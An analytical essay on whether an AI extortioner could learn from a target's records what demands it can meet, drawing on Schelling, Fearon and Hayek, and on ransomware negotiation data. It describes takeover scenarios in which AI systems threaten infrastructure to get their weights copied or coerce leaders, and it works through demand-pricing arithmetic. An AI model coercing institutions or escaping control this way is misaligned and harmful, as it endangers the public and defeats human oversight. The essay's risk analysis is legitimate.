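# Whether digital records tell an AI extortioner what its targets can deliver

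## What an extortioner has to know before setting a demand

Extortion means getting money, goods or actions out of someone by threat. An extortioner needs leverage, which is whatever makes the threat hurt, such as a stolen secret or a locked computer system. It also needs a demand that the target can fulfil. If the target can't, the extortioner gains nothing, however frightening the threat, and must either back down or carry out a threat that was worth more unused.

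Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have described systems that would face this problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that an AI outside human control could look for bargaining leverage by hacking critical systems or stealing sensitive information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such an AI might copy the cyber theft and blackmail of rogue states. The most concrete example is the "strike" in *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers how developers could justify calling an advanced system safe. In this scenario, AI systems already at work in hospitals, electric grids or food supply chains privately threaten to bring that infrastructure down unless their developers help them copy their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers elsewhere.

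An AI extortioner coerces institutions without running them, so it still needs what they produce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson adds that even a far stronger AI cannot steal output that does not exist yet. Thompson expects such an AI to pay in advance for what it wants. An AI that relied on threats instead would have to demand things people could make.

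None of this applies to an AI that can take what it wants. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separates what a country can seize or hold by strength alone from what it can get only by making the other side prefer an acceptable outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* also includes a scenario in which an AI takes over humanoid robots and doesn't need to bargain. Only an AI that is strong enough to hurt institutions but still depends on them has to work out what to demand.

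An extortioner's information gap is the difference between what it knows about a target and what it must know to set a demand that the target can and will meet. Views differ on how large this gap would be for an AI. Some hold that it could learn enough from email, accounts, surveillance and simulations of organizations, while others hold that the decisive knowledge is tacit, political or never written down.

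### Capacity, authority and willingness

An AI might, for example, threaten to disable a container port's scheduling software unless the port's director sends every shipment of electrical transformers for the next month to an inland depot the AI has picked.

The demand fails if the port lacks the capacity to meet it, where capacity means what a target could hand over or do if everyone in it cooperated. Large transformers travel on special rail wagons, and there may be none within reach. The demand also fails if the director lacks the authority, meaning that the people under threat cannot get the organization to comply. The director does not own the transformers. Their buyers, the shipping lines, customs officers, the dockworkers' union or an insurer might block the diversion, and may care little about the director's software. Even with the wagons and everyone's approval, the director may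 lack the willingness to comply, and prefer a fortnight of scheduling by hand to a criminal inquiry. Where the demand is for money, economists describe willingness by a reservation price, the most a target would pay rather than refuse.

An extortioner needs different evidence to judge a target's capacity, authority and willingness to comply. It can learn much about capacity from berth schedules and maintenance logs. Statutes and contracts define formal authority, but in practice authority may depend on whether the union's branch secretary and the harbour master are on speaking terms. No record exists of a target's willingness to give in to a particular threat until the threat arrives, because nobody has yet had to think about it.

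Two crises from the 1960s show that it can be easy or hard to know what a target can deliver. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling observes that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet government clearly could remove its missiles, and that the Americans had a fair idea how quickly and could more or less check the result. In 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam, partly to make its government restrain the Vietcong, the insurgents in the South. Schelling supposes, and admits he is only supposing, that Washington did not know in detail how much control Hanoi had over the insurgents, and that Hanoi may not have been sure either. If Hanoi was unsure, a spy with full access to its files would not have found the answer there.

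Some of what outsiders lack is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as a yard supervisor's sense of how full the container stacks can get before work stops. Outsiders also lack knowledge that people could write down but have not, out of habit or caution, or because the matter is undecided. One example is an understanding between the director and the union that nobody reroutes cargo in a holiday week. Much of what would make the AI's demand on the port fail is ordinary information that is not in a file, though sceptics tend to rely on Michael Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge and Friedrich Hayek's of local knowledge.

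What an extortioner can learn also depends on when it can see the target's records. Snapshot access gives it the target's files as they stood at one moment, while live access lets it follow the target's communications as the target decides how to respond. A copy of the port's servers made on 1 March includes the contracts and the wagon inventory, but not the minutes of the emergency board meeting that the threat prompts on 3 March. An extortioner with live access may see those minutes if the board meets, or takes its notes, somewhere the extortioner can monitor.

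### The arithmetic of a single demand

Economists have a standard method for choosing a seller's price when the seller does not know what a buyer will pay, and it also applies to an extortioner who makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. In a simple case, the target will pay any sum it can, and its capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10 million. A demand for *d* million then succeeds with probability 1 − *d*/10 and yields *d*(1 − *d*/10) million on average. Demands for $2 million and $8 million both yield $1.6 million on average, because the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 20%. The best demand is $5 million, which fails half the time and yields $2.5 million on average. An extortioner that knew the target's exact capacity would demand that amount and average $5 million, twice as much.

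Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, give the general form. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) If *Q*(*p*) is the number of victims who would pay a ransom *p*, and *c* is the cost of handling each payment, the profit before fixed costs is (*p* − *c*)*Q*(*p*). The best uniform ransom satisfies

(*p* − *c*)/*p* = −1/*η*(*p*),

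where *η*, the price elasticity, is the percentage change in the number of payers when the ransom rises by one percent. When *Q* is a straight line, fewer than half of the victims should be willing to pay the best ransom. The $5 million example is the limiting case in which handling costs nothing and the share is exactly half. Frequent refusals, then, need not mean that an extortioner has miscalculated. They are what to expect when it knows the spread of limits across its targets and nothing about the target in front of it.

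If the extortioner learns from records that the target's capacity lies between *a* and *b*, with every value equally likely, a demand *d* in that range succeeds with probability (*b* − *d*)/(*b* − *a*). The average gain, *d*(*b* − *d*)/(*b* − *a*), peaks at *d* = *b*/2. The best demand is the larger of *a* and *b*/2, because the target can certainly meet a demand of *a*.

| Range of possible capacity | Best single demand | Chance of success | Average gain | Average gain with exact knowledge |
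|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–10 million | $5 million | 50% | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| $2–10 million | $5 million | 63% | $3.1 million | $6 million |
| $4–10 million | $5 million | 83% | $4.2 million | $7 million |
| $5–7 million | $5 million | 100% | $5 million | $6 million |

The best demand is $5 million in every row, and the records improve the chance that it succeeds. Once the floor of the range is at least half the ceiling, the extortioner can ask for the floor and never fail. It still forgoes some money, $1 million on average in the last row, but it needs only a reliable floor, not the exact figure. This is the best argument for the view that records are enough, because a bank statement or a stock list can supply a floor, as long as nobody else has a prior claim on the money or the goods.

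Targets sometimes fall into distinct groups, each with its own limit on what it can pay. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) considers two such groups and proves that the best single demand always equals one of the two limits. If a target is equally likely to have a limit of $1 million or $3 million, demanding $1 million yields $1 million, while demanding $3 million yields $1.5 million on average but fails half the time. No demand in between does better than $3 million. In this case, one fact that identified the target's group would be more useful than extensive detail about its finances.

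In the calculation so far, a refusal costs the extortioner nothing, which is seldom true. Schelling recalls a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, and the mate laughs because a man with his throat cut cannot tell them anything. An AI that runs on the electricity grid it is threatening has much the same problem. If carrying out the threat costs $2 million, the best demand in the $0–10 million case drops from $5 million to $4 million. That demand succeeds 60% of the time and brings in an average of $1.6 million after the cost of the failures. When failure is expensive, the extortioner should ask for less, and knowing the floor is worth more.

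### Vetoes, deadlines and long chains of steps

The calculation treats capacity as the only uncertainty. In the last row of the table, a $5 million demand always succeeds. But suppose there is a 40% chance that someone the records do not mention, such as a regulator or a lender with the right to block unusual transfers, will veto any payment. The average gain then falls to 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million. Asking for $2 million would reduce it further, to $1.2 million, because the veto applies to payments of any size. If the veto applied only above a certain amount, a smaller demand could help, but the extortioner would have to know the threshold. Better accounts would not remove this uncertainty, because they do not show who has the authority to block a payment.

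Schelling thought the main danger in treating a government as one person was that the people who feel a threat most keenly may not be in charge, or the people in charge may have nothing to gain by yielding. He points to the Japanese surrender of 1945, which owed as much to shifts of authority inside the government as to individuals changing their minds. His other example is Hitler, whom he calls uncoercible. Some of Hitler's generals were open to coercion, but they lacked the organization to act, and their plot failed. Anyone who predicted Germany's actions from a list of what people in Berlin feared would have been misled.

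Demands for action also need a workable deadline. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. A deterrent threat can be vague about time and stay in place indefinitely, but a compellent threat has to specify what the target must do, how much of it, and by when. If the deadline is too soon, the target can't comply, and if it is too distant, the target doesn't need to. The threat can work only if compliance is physically or administratively feasible before the pressure runs out, so a coercer who moves from slow pressure to a sudden crisis has to change the demands to match. A target's capacity therefore depends on the deadline, since the port might be able to manage the diversion in six weeks but not by Thursday.

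Meeting a demand can also take many steps, all of which have to work. Diverting the transformers takes new customs filings, a change of berth, wagons, a crew, a slot at the depot and several other things. If there are ten steps and each is 90% likely to succeed, the whole demand succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). For a 90% chance overall, each step would have to be about 99% reliable. These figures assume that the steps fail independently and that nobody finds a way round a blocked one. The odds are better than 35% if staff who want to comply find a way round, as they often will, or if a single cause, such as a strike, would stop all ten steps together. Even so, an AI that wants hardware or electricity has more to find out than one that wants cash.

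An extortioner needs less knowledge if it demands a result and leaves the method to the target. Schelling's example is the extortionist who wants money and does not care how the victim gets it. The people with the local knowledge then do the planning. But Schelling notes that results are harder to judge than deeds. A target may try and fail, or succeed without trying, and the extortioner may be unable to tell honest failure from defiance. Even with this approach, someone has to know that the target can achieve the result.

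### Why the target's word counts for little

Asking the target what it can deliver seldom works, even though the director knows about the wagons and the union, and both sides would be better off avoiding a threat carried out over an impossible demand. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, state A picks a new division of whatever is in dispute, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. If A knew the most B would give up without fighting, it would take exactly that much and there would be no war. When B's limit is private information, taking a larger share gains A more if B accepts but makes war more likely. Unless war would be very damaging to A, its best choice carries some risk of war.

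Fearon then lets B make an announcement before A moves. If certain words would lead A to demand less, B does best to say them whatever its real limit is, so A learns nothing from them. In any equilibrium where A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same thing regardless of what B says, and the risk of war does not change. Similarly, a port would tell the AI that it had no wagons even if it had plenty.

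Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. Russian officials told Germany, directly and indirectly, that Russia would fight if Austria moved to crush Serbia. This was true but had little effect on German beliefs, because the Germans knew that Russia had reason to say so whether or not it would fight. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To carry information, a statement has to involve a burden or risk that a less determined speaker would not accept, as mobilizing an army does, and signals of that kind can themselves bring on the war.

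Sometimes a target cannot prove the truth without harming itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not have changed the Russians' minds by talking, because they would have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A company under extortion faces a similar problem if the only proof that it cannot pay is in financial records that also contain information it badly wants to keep private.

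Fearon's model needs some adjustment to fit extortion. Its State B only has to accept what State A has already taken, so the model doesn't cover a B that is willing to comply but unable to. The target of a compellent threat has to act, and it can misstate its capacity and authority to do so as well as its willingness. The extortioner therefore has more claims to discount.

Private records would help an AI most in setting a demand. Nobody wrote last year's wagon inventory to influence an extortioner, so it is better evidence than anything the director says under threat. Live access might even reveal the reservation price while the board is still arguing about it.

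A target's willingness to comply is the hardest thing to predict, because the threat itself changes it. Schelling notes that when a threat demands action, complying is conspicuous and looks like submission in a way that merely holding back does not. Bombing North Vietnam may have given its leaders more reason to cut their support for the insurgents, but it also made being seen to do so more damaging. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in the island of Quemoy but could not let itself be forced to leave. The target must also believe that complying will end the matter, and Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have trouble giving that assurance. Some targets refuse out of resentment. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people often reject offers they consider unfair, even when accepting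 would leave them better off. A February email in which the port's director calls the transformer traffic more trouble than it is worth is therefore a poor guide to what the director will do in March, facing an ultimatum and with reporters at the gate.

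## The argument that AI can gather local knowledge, and the replies to it

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. The recent debate about AI and local knowledge is mostly over whether Hayek's reply still holds. It usually concerns planners and head offices, and only some of its conclusions apply to an extortioner.

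### What Hayek, Polanyi and Scott claimed

Hayek's subject is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place." His examples include a machine that stands idle part of the day, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and a shipper who makes a living from half-empty tramp steamers. Statistics omit such things because their compilers have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the difference may be what matters for a decision. The facts also go out of date. In Hayek's account, goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, and one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver.

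The shipper could easily say which steamers have room on Tuesday, but Hayek claims that nobody can collect all such facts from everyone in time to use them, and that prices let economies work without doing so. When tin becomes scarce, its users need only notice that it costs more. This argument is much stronger against a planner, who needs the facts about everyone, than against an extortioner, who may need only a few dozen facts about one port. But Hayek adds that others can use a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to that person or make it with his "active coöperation," and an extortioner that finds out about the idle machine still needs someone to run it.

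The philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge is usually summarized as "We can know more than we can tell." Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager whose customer wants more time to repay a loan. She senses from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings that something is wrong, but she couldn't list the cues any more than a pianist could give the angle of each finger.

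Polanyi's claim is about what people can tell, and it leaves open whether a machine could learn the same skill some other way. Driving was one of his examples, and some cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a physical task, whereas the bank manager is interpreting a person. It also points out that somebody would already have selected what to record about her meetings, perhaps the transcript and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake. The point about selection holds however capable the AI is. A bank keeps a loan file to justify a loan, and the file may contain nothing about how much cash the borrower could raise at short notice.

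*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, describes how governments made societies "legible" by imposing maps, surnames and standard measures, and what they lost by doing so. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony counted the saleable timber, ignored everything else that grew there, and then planted new forests to match their tables. The second generation of trees did badly. Scott also discusses the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly shut down a workplace by following the rulebook exactly, because the rulebook leaves out the improvising that normally gets the work done.

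Scott does not conclude that official records are useless to outsiders. Governments used them for centuries to tax and conscript people, and had largely created them for that purpose. The disasters in his book came when planners tried to use such records to redesign farms and cities.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) groups large language models with Scott's statistics and Hayek's prices as "coarse-grainings," summaries that discard detail so that people can deal with something too big to grasp whole. Training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting that it will do worse in rare situations, and its output may not show when it is in one. An ultimatum from an AI would be a rare situation for almost any organization.

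### How AI could move control to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) accept that Hayek's conclusion follows if local knowledge has to stay where it is, but they argue that AI will increasingly make it portable. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, such as a café franchise and the people who run two of its cafés. Each manager needs both a physical asset, the shop and its ovens, and an information asset, her knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes, and the physical asset is worth nothing without the knowledge.

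The parties first settle who owns what, then decide how much effort to put in, and finally bargain over the proceeds. No contract can specify the effort in advance, so people put in more when they expect to keep more of the proceeds. Their share depends partly on what they could earn if the bargaining broke down.

Suppose, leaving local knowledge aside for the moment, that a little more effort by one manager adds *v* to what she and headquarters can produce with her café alone. If headquarters owns both cafés and coordinates them, the same effort adds *λv*, where *λ* is at least 1. If the manager owns her café and goes it alone, she gets *αv*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could come together. This gives the partnership with headquarters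 a weight of 1/6 and the manager's solo option a weight of 1/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, or *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters always has more incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If a manager could earn a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

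If, as Hayek assumed, the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, the result reverses and local ownership is always better. Headquarters gains nothing by owning ovens it does not know how to use well, and managers who lose the option of working on their own put in less effort.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes this through two channels. One is codification, turning what people know into records that others can use. AI can make scanned archives searchable and extract know-how from transcripts and recordings of experts at work. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find such preferences in its sales data. Once the knowledge is transferable, headquarters can own it together with the ovens, and the condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α* applies again.

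The other channel is processing capacity. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only *K* of them, the sufficient condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and an *α* of 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 6.2 times as productive if headquarters can follow two of the cafés, but 1.24 times is enough if it can follow all ten. AI raises *K*, because a single system can take in hundreds of pages or more at once and search far larger collections.

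The early evidence in the chapter comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each store should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invested more in information technology grew larger.

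These facts are consistent with the model but hardly test it. Chains had other reasons to grow, such as buying in bulk, and nearly all the evidence predates language models. The chapter's one example of a language model in charge is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a 2025 model run a small shop. The shop failed to make a profit, though today's models are much more capable. The retail cases show that a head office can run many sites from data it has paid to collect. Both companies also had authority over the stores.

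### The replies

The economist Avi Goldfarb, who discussed the chapter in the same volume, questions where the tacit knowledge is. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he observes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, among people who understand marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in the franchise manual. AI might then bring headquarters' knowledge to a café owner, who could run the business without the franchise. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly to many users, as personal computers and the internet did.

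Both points matter for extortion. A port's manuals may cover its cranes thoroughly but not how its finance director persuades lenders to release money, so an extortioner could understand the port's operations and still misjudge its ability to raise a payment. If AI spreads as widely as Goldfarb expects, targets can also use it to work out what an extortioner could learn from their files.

cpwalker, in *Context Engineering*, an essay from 2026, makes a more detailed objection. The author, who has worked for the data company Palantir and now works in legal AI, argues that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat codification as all-or-nothing, free, and without loss. In practice somebody has to decide what an AI should see and how much weight to give it, and has to keep revising those choices as the business changes. The essay calls this work context engineering and argues that its cost doesn't disappear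 as AI improves, because people then give AI harder tasks.

In one of cpwalker's examples, a young company spends three years accepting risky contract terms, including loose limits on its liability, because it needs the business. An AI that later reads all of those contracts in the company's files will mistake the terms for the company's normal standards, and the person who can correct it is the lawyer who was there when the policy changed. An extortioner with the same files could conclude that the company gives way easily.

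Another of the essay's examples, however, supports the argument that AI can gather local knowledge. cpwalker built a system to analyse hundreds of sales calls, and it found something nobody at the company had noticed, which was that customers in one part of the market were describing the same unmet need in almost the same words. An AI that reads everything can therefore find things that no insider knows, although in this case an insider had told it what to look for. cpwalker accepts that training models on experts' feedback might capture much of what now needs an insider, but thinks that such training fixes knowledge at one date while local facts keep changing. According to the essay, cpwalker will have been too sceptical if by 2028 general-purpose AI can handle complex company work without much continuing human help of this kind.

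At least one AI company takes a similar view. Thinking Machines, as quoted by DBx (2026) on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, says central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", not for lack of intelligence. The company adds that a centralized intelligence would meet the same difficulty.

Cosmos Institute goes further and argues that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, yet co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed. Similarly, a board's willingness to give in to a threat forms partly in response to the threat, though an AI that read more beforehand could better estimate how likely the board was to give in.

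### What an extortioner cannot borrow from a head office

The argument about processing capacity applies almost unchanged to an extortioner. A human criminal with a copy of a company's mail server has to guess which few hundred messages are worth reading. An AI could read them all, compare them with the company's accounts, and do the same for many companies at once. If the volume of material were the only obstacle to setting a good demand, AI would remove most of that obstacle.

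Walmart could connect its stores to headquarters because it owned them, but an extortioner gets only what the target codified for its own purposes, and can't openly ask anyone to fill the gaps. cpwalker describes how Palantir engineers worked inside clients' businesses to learn which procedures were followed and which existed only on paper. A threatened port would not knowingly help an extortioner learn this, although an AI already employed there might learn much of it through its work.

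In the model, headquarters then takes over the ovens along with the knowledge. Nothing equivalent happens in extortion. The AI obtains a copy of the wagon inventory, but it still depends on the people at the port to move the wagons.

People may also withhold what they know. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, technology alone determines whether headquarters can acquire a manager's knowledge. But their formula shows why she might object. Once headquarters owns both the knowledge and the café, she loses the *α*/2 term, which is what her solo option was worth to her in bargaining. Even a loyal employee can therefore have a reason to keep something back, and a target of extortion has a much stronger one, because whatever it reveals about its capacity can raise the demand.

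*AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists getting people to reveal what they know truthfully among the problems that comprehensive planning by AI would face, along with "metric gaming," in which people work to improve a figure instead of the thing it measures. Planners can at least reward accurate reports. An extortioner can try threatening people who mislead it, but it must detect the deception before it can punish them.

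Even files that predate the threat can mislead, because people wrote many of them to persuade somebody else. A cash forecast prepared for a bank may be too optimistic, and a budget request to head office may understate the money available. Once people at the target suspect an outsider is reading their messages, they can write with that reader in mind or move important conversations elsewhere.

An AI that can read many independent sources is hard to deceive for long about physical capacity. A port can alter its own wagon list, but it would struggle to make the list agree with the railway's invoices, the maintenance contractor's records and a satellite photograph of the sidings. But if a director has discussed a payment with the insurers only by telephone, the AI has no such records to check the director's claim that they would never allow it.

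### The same disagreement in writing on AI takeover

Writers who think AI could overpower humanity tend to assume it would have or could get information about institutions. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs no cleverer than people could win by numbers alone. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. In his scenario, companies would bring such AIs into high-level decision-making, and the AIs could use threats to make political leaders and chief executives cooperate.

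In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI would have ample capacity to read the files, and it would often have live access to a target's systems because the target had installed it. Karnofsky does not discuss how the AIs would learn whether a leader had the authority to deliver what they demanded. But the AIs also recruit human allies, who could supply local knowledge missing from the files.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more confident still. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the contest to a game against a strong chess program, where an onlooker can be sure who will win without being able to predict the moves. The comparison is about overall superiority. Since both chess players can see the whole board, it does not explain how an AI would find out what a given institution can do.

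Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a sceptical argument from chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. Small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so better measurement improves predictions only a little. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk. A player who measured the starting position five times as precisely could predict one more bounce. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate.

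Heninger and Johnson's argument is about brains and has little bearing on institutional records. Chaos might prevent an AI from forecasting what a tired director will say at midnight, but it does not affect whether the port has wagons. They also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not. Those statistics could be enough for an extortioner with a thousand targets, which needs to know how many will pay and not which ones, but not for one that depends on a single port.

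Critics of the chaos argument say that a capable AI would plan around what it can't predict. One reader's comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes this point about an AI that devises plans for people, and another, on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, adds that more control over outcomes reduces the need for long-range forecasts. Both points are reasons to make modest demands that a target could meet under almost any circumstances. They help less when the AI needs something that only a particular group of people can do, because it would be threatening those people precisely for lack of direct control over them.

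In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge in organizations is tacit and unwritten, so AI will have to learn some complex work one organization at a time. The paper is about how fast businesses can adopt AI, and those businesses want it to succeed. An outsider making threats would have to learn with less help.

### Whether seizing takes less knowledge than governing

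A confident reader can answer most of the sceptics by pointing out that Hayek's board had to decide what everyone should produce, while an AI extortioner that only seizes things can leave those decisions to others.

An AI clearly needs less local knowledge to destroy something than to make it work. To disable a port's scheduling software, it has to understand the software, but it can know very little about the union, the insurers and the dockside customs that the software serves. Scott's planners failed because they lacked the local knowledge needed to build something that worked, and an attacker who only wants to stop it working can do without most of that knowledge.

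The answer also holds for simple payments. The target can work out how to raise the money, so the extortioner mainly needs to know a sum the target can raise and whether anyone can block the transfer. Money also offers a way around Hayek's problem of local knowledge. An AI that wanted transformers could extort cash and buy them on the open market, where a high enough price would lead people who could spare one to sell. It would need sellers who were willing to deal with it or didn't know who the buyer was, and the market would have to keep working despite its threats. Transformers would also have to be available. If manufacturers had already sold their next two years' output, the AI would again have to press particular people to change their plans.

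The answer is much less certain to hold when the AI needs skilled cooperation. Suppose it orders a utility's engineers to keep a data centre supplied with power through the winter. The engineers know which substation fails in wet weather and which contractor will come out on a Sunday. The AI can use that knowledge only while they choose to apply it. They could follow every instruction exactly, as Scott's strikers do, and let the supply fail. To tell sabotage from bad luck, the AI would have to know nearly as much about the network as they do. It might manage this if the network had plenty of sensors and the AI had studied years of faults. Electricity is also a favourable case for the AI, because meters record whether the power arrived. In work such as research or negotiation, people can more easily hold back effort without being caught.

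The problem grows with the number of demands. A port can divert transformers once and recover, but the grid waiting for them may power the AI. Hayek notes that even a large mechanized plant relies on outside suppliers for roof tiles, stationery and many other things that its plans take for granted. An AI that made continuing demands on a few hundred institutions would have to know which of them supplied the others, and adjust its demands on each as the rest complied, failed or ran short. It would then be doing much of a planner's work while relying on informants who had good reason to mislead it.

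## How ransomware gangs priced demands from victims' accounts

Ransomware gangs break into an organization's network, lock its files and offer to sell it the key. Since about 2019, many have also copied files before locking them and threatened to publish or sell the copies, a practice called double extortion. Good backups let a victim manage without the key but don't keep stolen files private. Copying the files also gives the gang snapshot access, which may include the victim's accounts, contracts and insurance policies. Police forces, security companies and leakers have preserved hundreds of the negotiations that followed, so these gangs are the best-documented extortioners who had a target's records when they set their demands.

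### Prices that followed revenue

Early gangs charged every victim the same amount. The gang behind CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, demanded $400 or €400 from each. Later gangs used price discrimination, basing each demand on what they thought the victim could pay. *We wait, because we know you* (Hack and Wu, 2021), a study for the security company Fox-IT, part of NCC Group, examined more than 700 negotiations to see how well this worked.

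Of those negotiations, 681 involved one strain of ransomware in 2019, when targeted attacks on companies were still fairly new. Another 30, from late 2020 and early 2021, involved a second strain whose owners went after large, profitable businesses. In the 2019 group, 116 victims (17%) paid an average of about $401,000. Hack and Wu knew the annual revenue of 32 of these payers and calculated what each had paid per million dollars of revenue.

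The ten companies with revenue of at least $100 million paid a median of about 0.22% of a year's revenue, while smaller companies paid a median of about 1.06%. Large companies paid more in dollars but a smaller share of their revenue. The later group shows the same pattern. A Fortune 500 company with revenue of $17.5 billion paid $14.4 million, about 0.08%, while a company with revenue of $16 million paid $350,000, or 2.2%.

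Revenue still predicted individual payments only loosely. In the 2019 group, a company with revenue of $60 million paid about $64,000, while one with $56 million paid $728,000.

### Whether the gangs knew the limit

Hack and Wu conclude that the gangs knew what a victim would pay before negotiations started. Their main evidence is that payments tended to rise with the victim's revenue. But the same pattern would appear if a gang opened with a guess and lowered it until the victim agreed, because bigger companies can usually afford more. Hack and Wu did not study how gangs chose their opening prices, and in slides for a talk on the research they say only that the final price "maybe" indicates the gang's baseline. They also think the gangs improved their prices by trial and error, which would teach a gang how the most its targets would pay varied from one to another, but not the most a particular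 victim would pay.

The discounts in the same study are hard to reconcile with such exact knowledge. One victim negotiated a $12 million demand down to $1.5 million. Two companies each faced a $1 million demand, and one paid $350,000 while the other paid $150,000. In two thirds of the cases examined, the victim got a discount of more than half.

In another case the gang asked for $13 million and said its algorithms set a different price for each client based on the client's finances and line of business. It then asked the victim twice what price would not be too high. The victim offered $300,000 and then $350,000, and the gang replied that it would consider nothing below ten times that. Two offers later, it accepted $500,000.

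The victim in that case had called itself a very small company. Hack and Wu list a $500,000 payment to the same group by a company with an estimated revenue of $1 billion. If this was the same company, the gang yielded to its plea of poverty despite having copied about two terabytes of its files. In Fearon's model, such pleas should have no effect, because any victim would make them. This victim also said it was prepared for the consequences if the gang rejected its final offer, a risk that a company with more to lose from publication might not have taken.

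The Fortune 500 company did worse with the same approach. It said it could pay at most $2.25 million. The gang answered with the company's public revenue figure and a rough estimate of the labour cost of restoring more than 5,000 servers. The company paid $14.4 million, half of the $28.75 million demanded. Hack and Wu saw no sign that the gang had studied the company's accounts closely, and they suspect that people who can break into networks are often poor at reading complex financial statements. They add that a company with high revenue may not have millions in cryptocurrency ready to send. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) similarly says that gangs can use a victim's private finances and business plans but need effort to find and interpret them.

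Public revenue figures were enough to show that a claim about the most a large company could pay was implausible, but not to establish the true figure. If the stolen files had contained that figure, gangs would have had little use for an insider at DigitalMint, a firm that negotiated for victims, who told a gang what his clients would pay.

### Two explanations for the discounts

The security company NordStellar has since analysed 246 leaked negotiations from 2020 to 2026 in *Breaking down ransomware negotiations*. It found that victims paid in 25.6% of them, at a median discount of 57%. The largest discount was 96.2%, which matches a drop from $13 million to $500,000, so it may be the case Hack and Wu describe.

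A 57% discount means that the opening demand was more than twice the final price. Gangs may open too high because they don't know the victim's limit, and lower the demand to find it. Or they may have a fair idea of where they will settle, and add a margin to bargain away. TechRadar's *This is a sales tactic* reports that the NordStellar study found gangs often take 25–67% off at once if the victim replies quickly. This favours the second explanation, because a gang that discounts so heavily before the victim has said anything about its finances can hardly have meant the first figure as an estimate of the limit.

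High opening demands may also help gangs close a deal. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks on organizations from Dutch police and incident-response files, and 237 leaked transcripts. In the Dutch cases, victims paid more often after a high demand followed by a discount than after a low fixed price. The researchers suggest two reasons. A victim who has first seen a much larger number may regard the discount as a good deal, and gangs tend to negotiate with victims they expect to be worth the trouble. If the first explanation is right, even a gang that knew a victim's limit exactly would have a reason to start above it.

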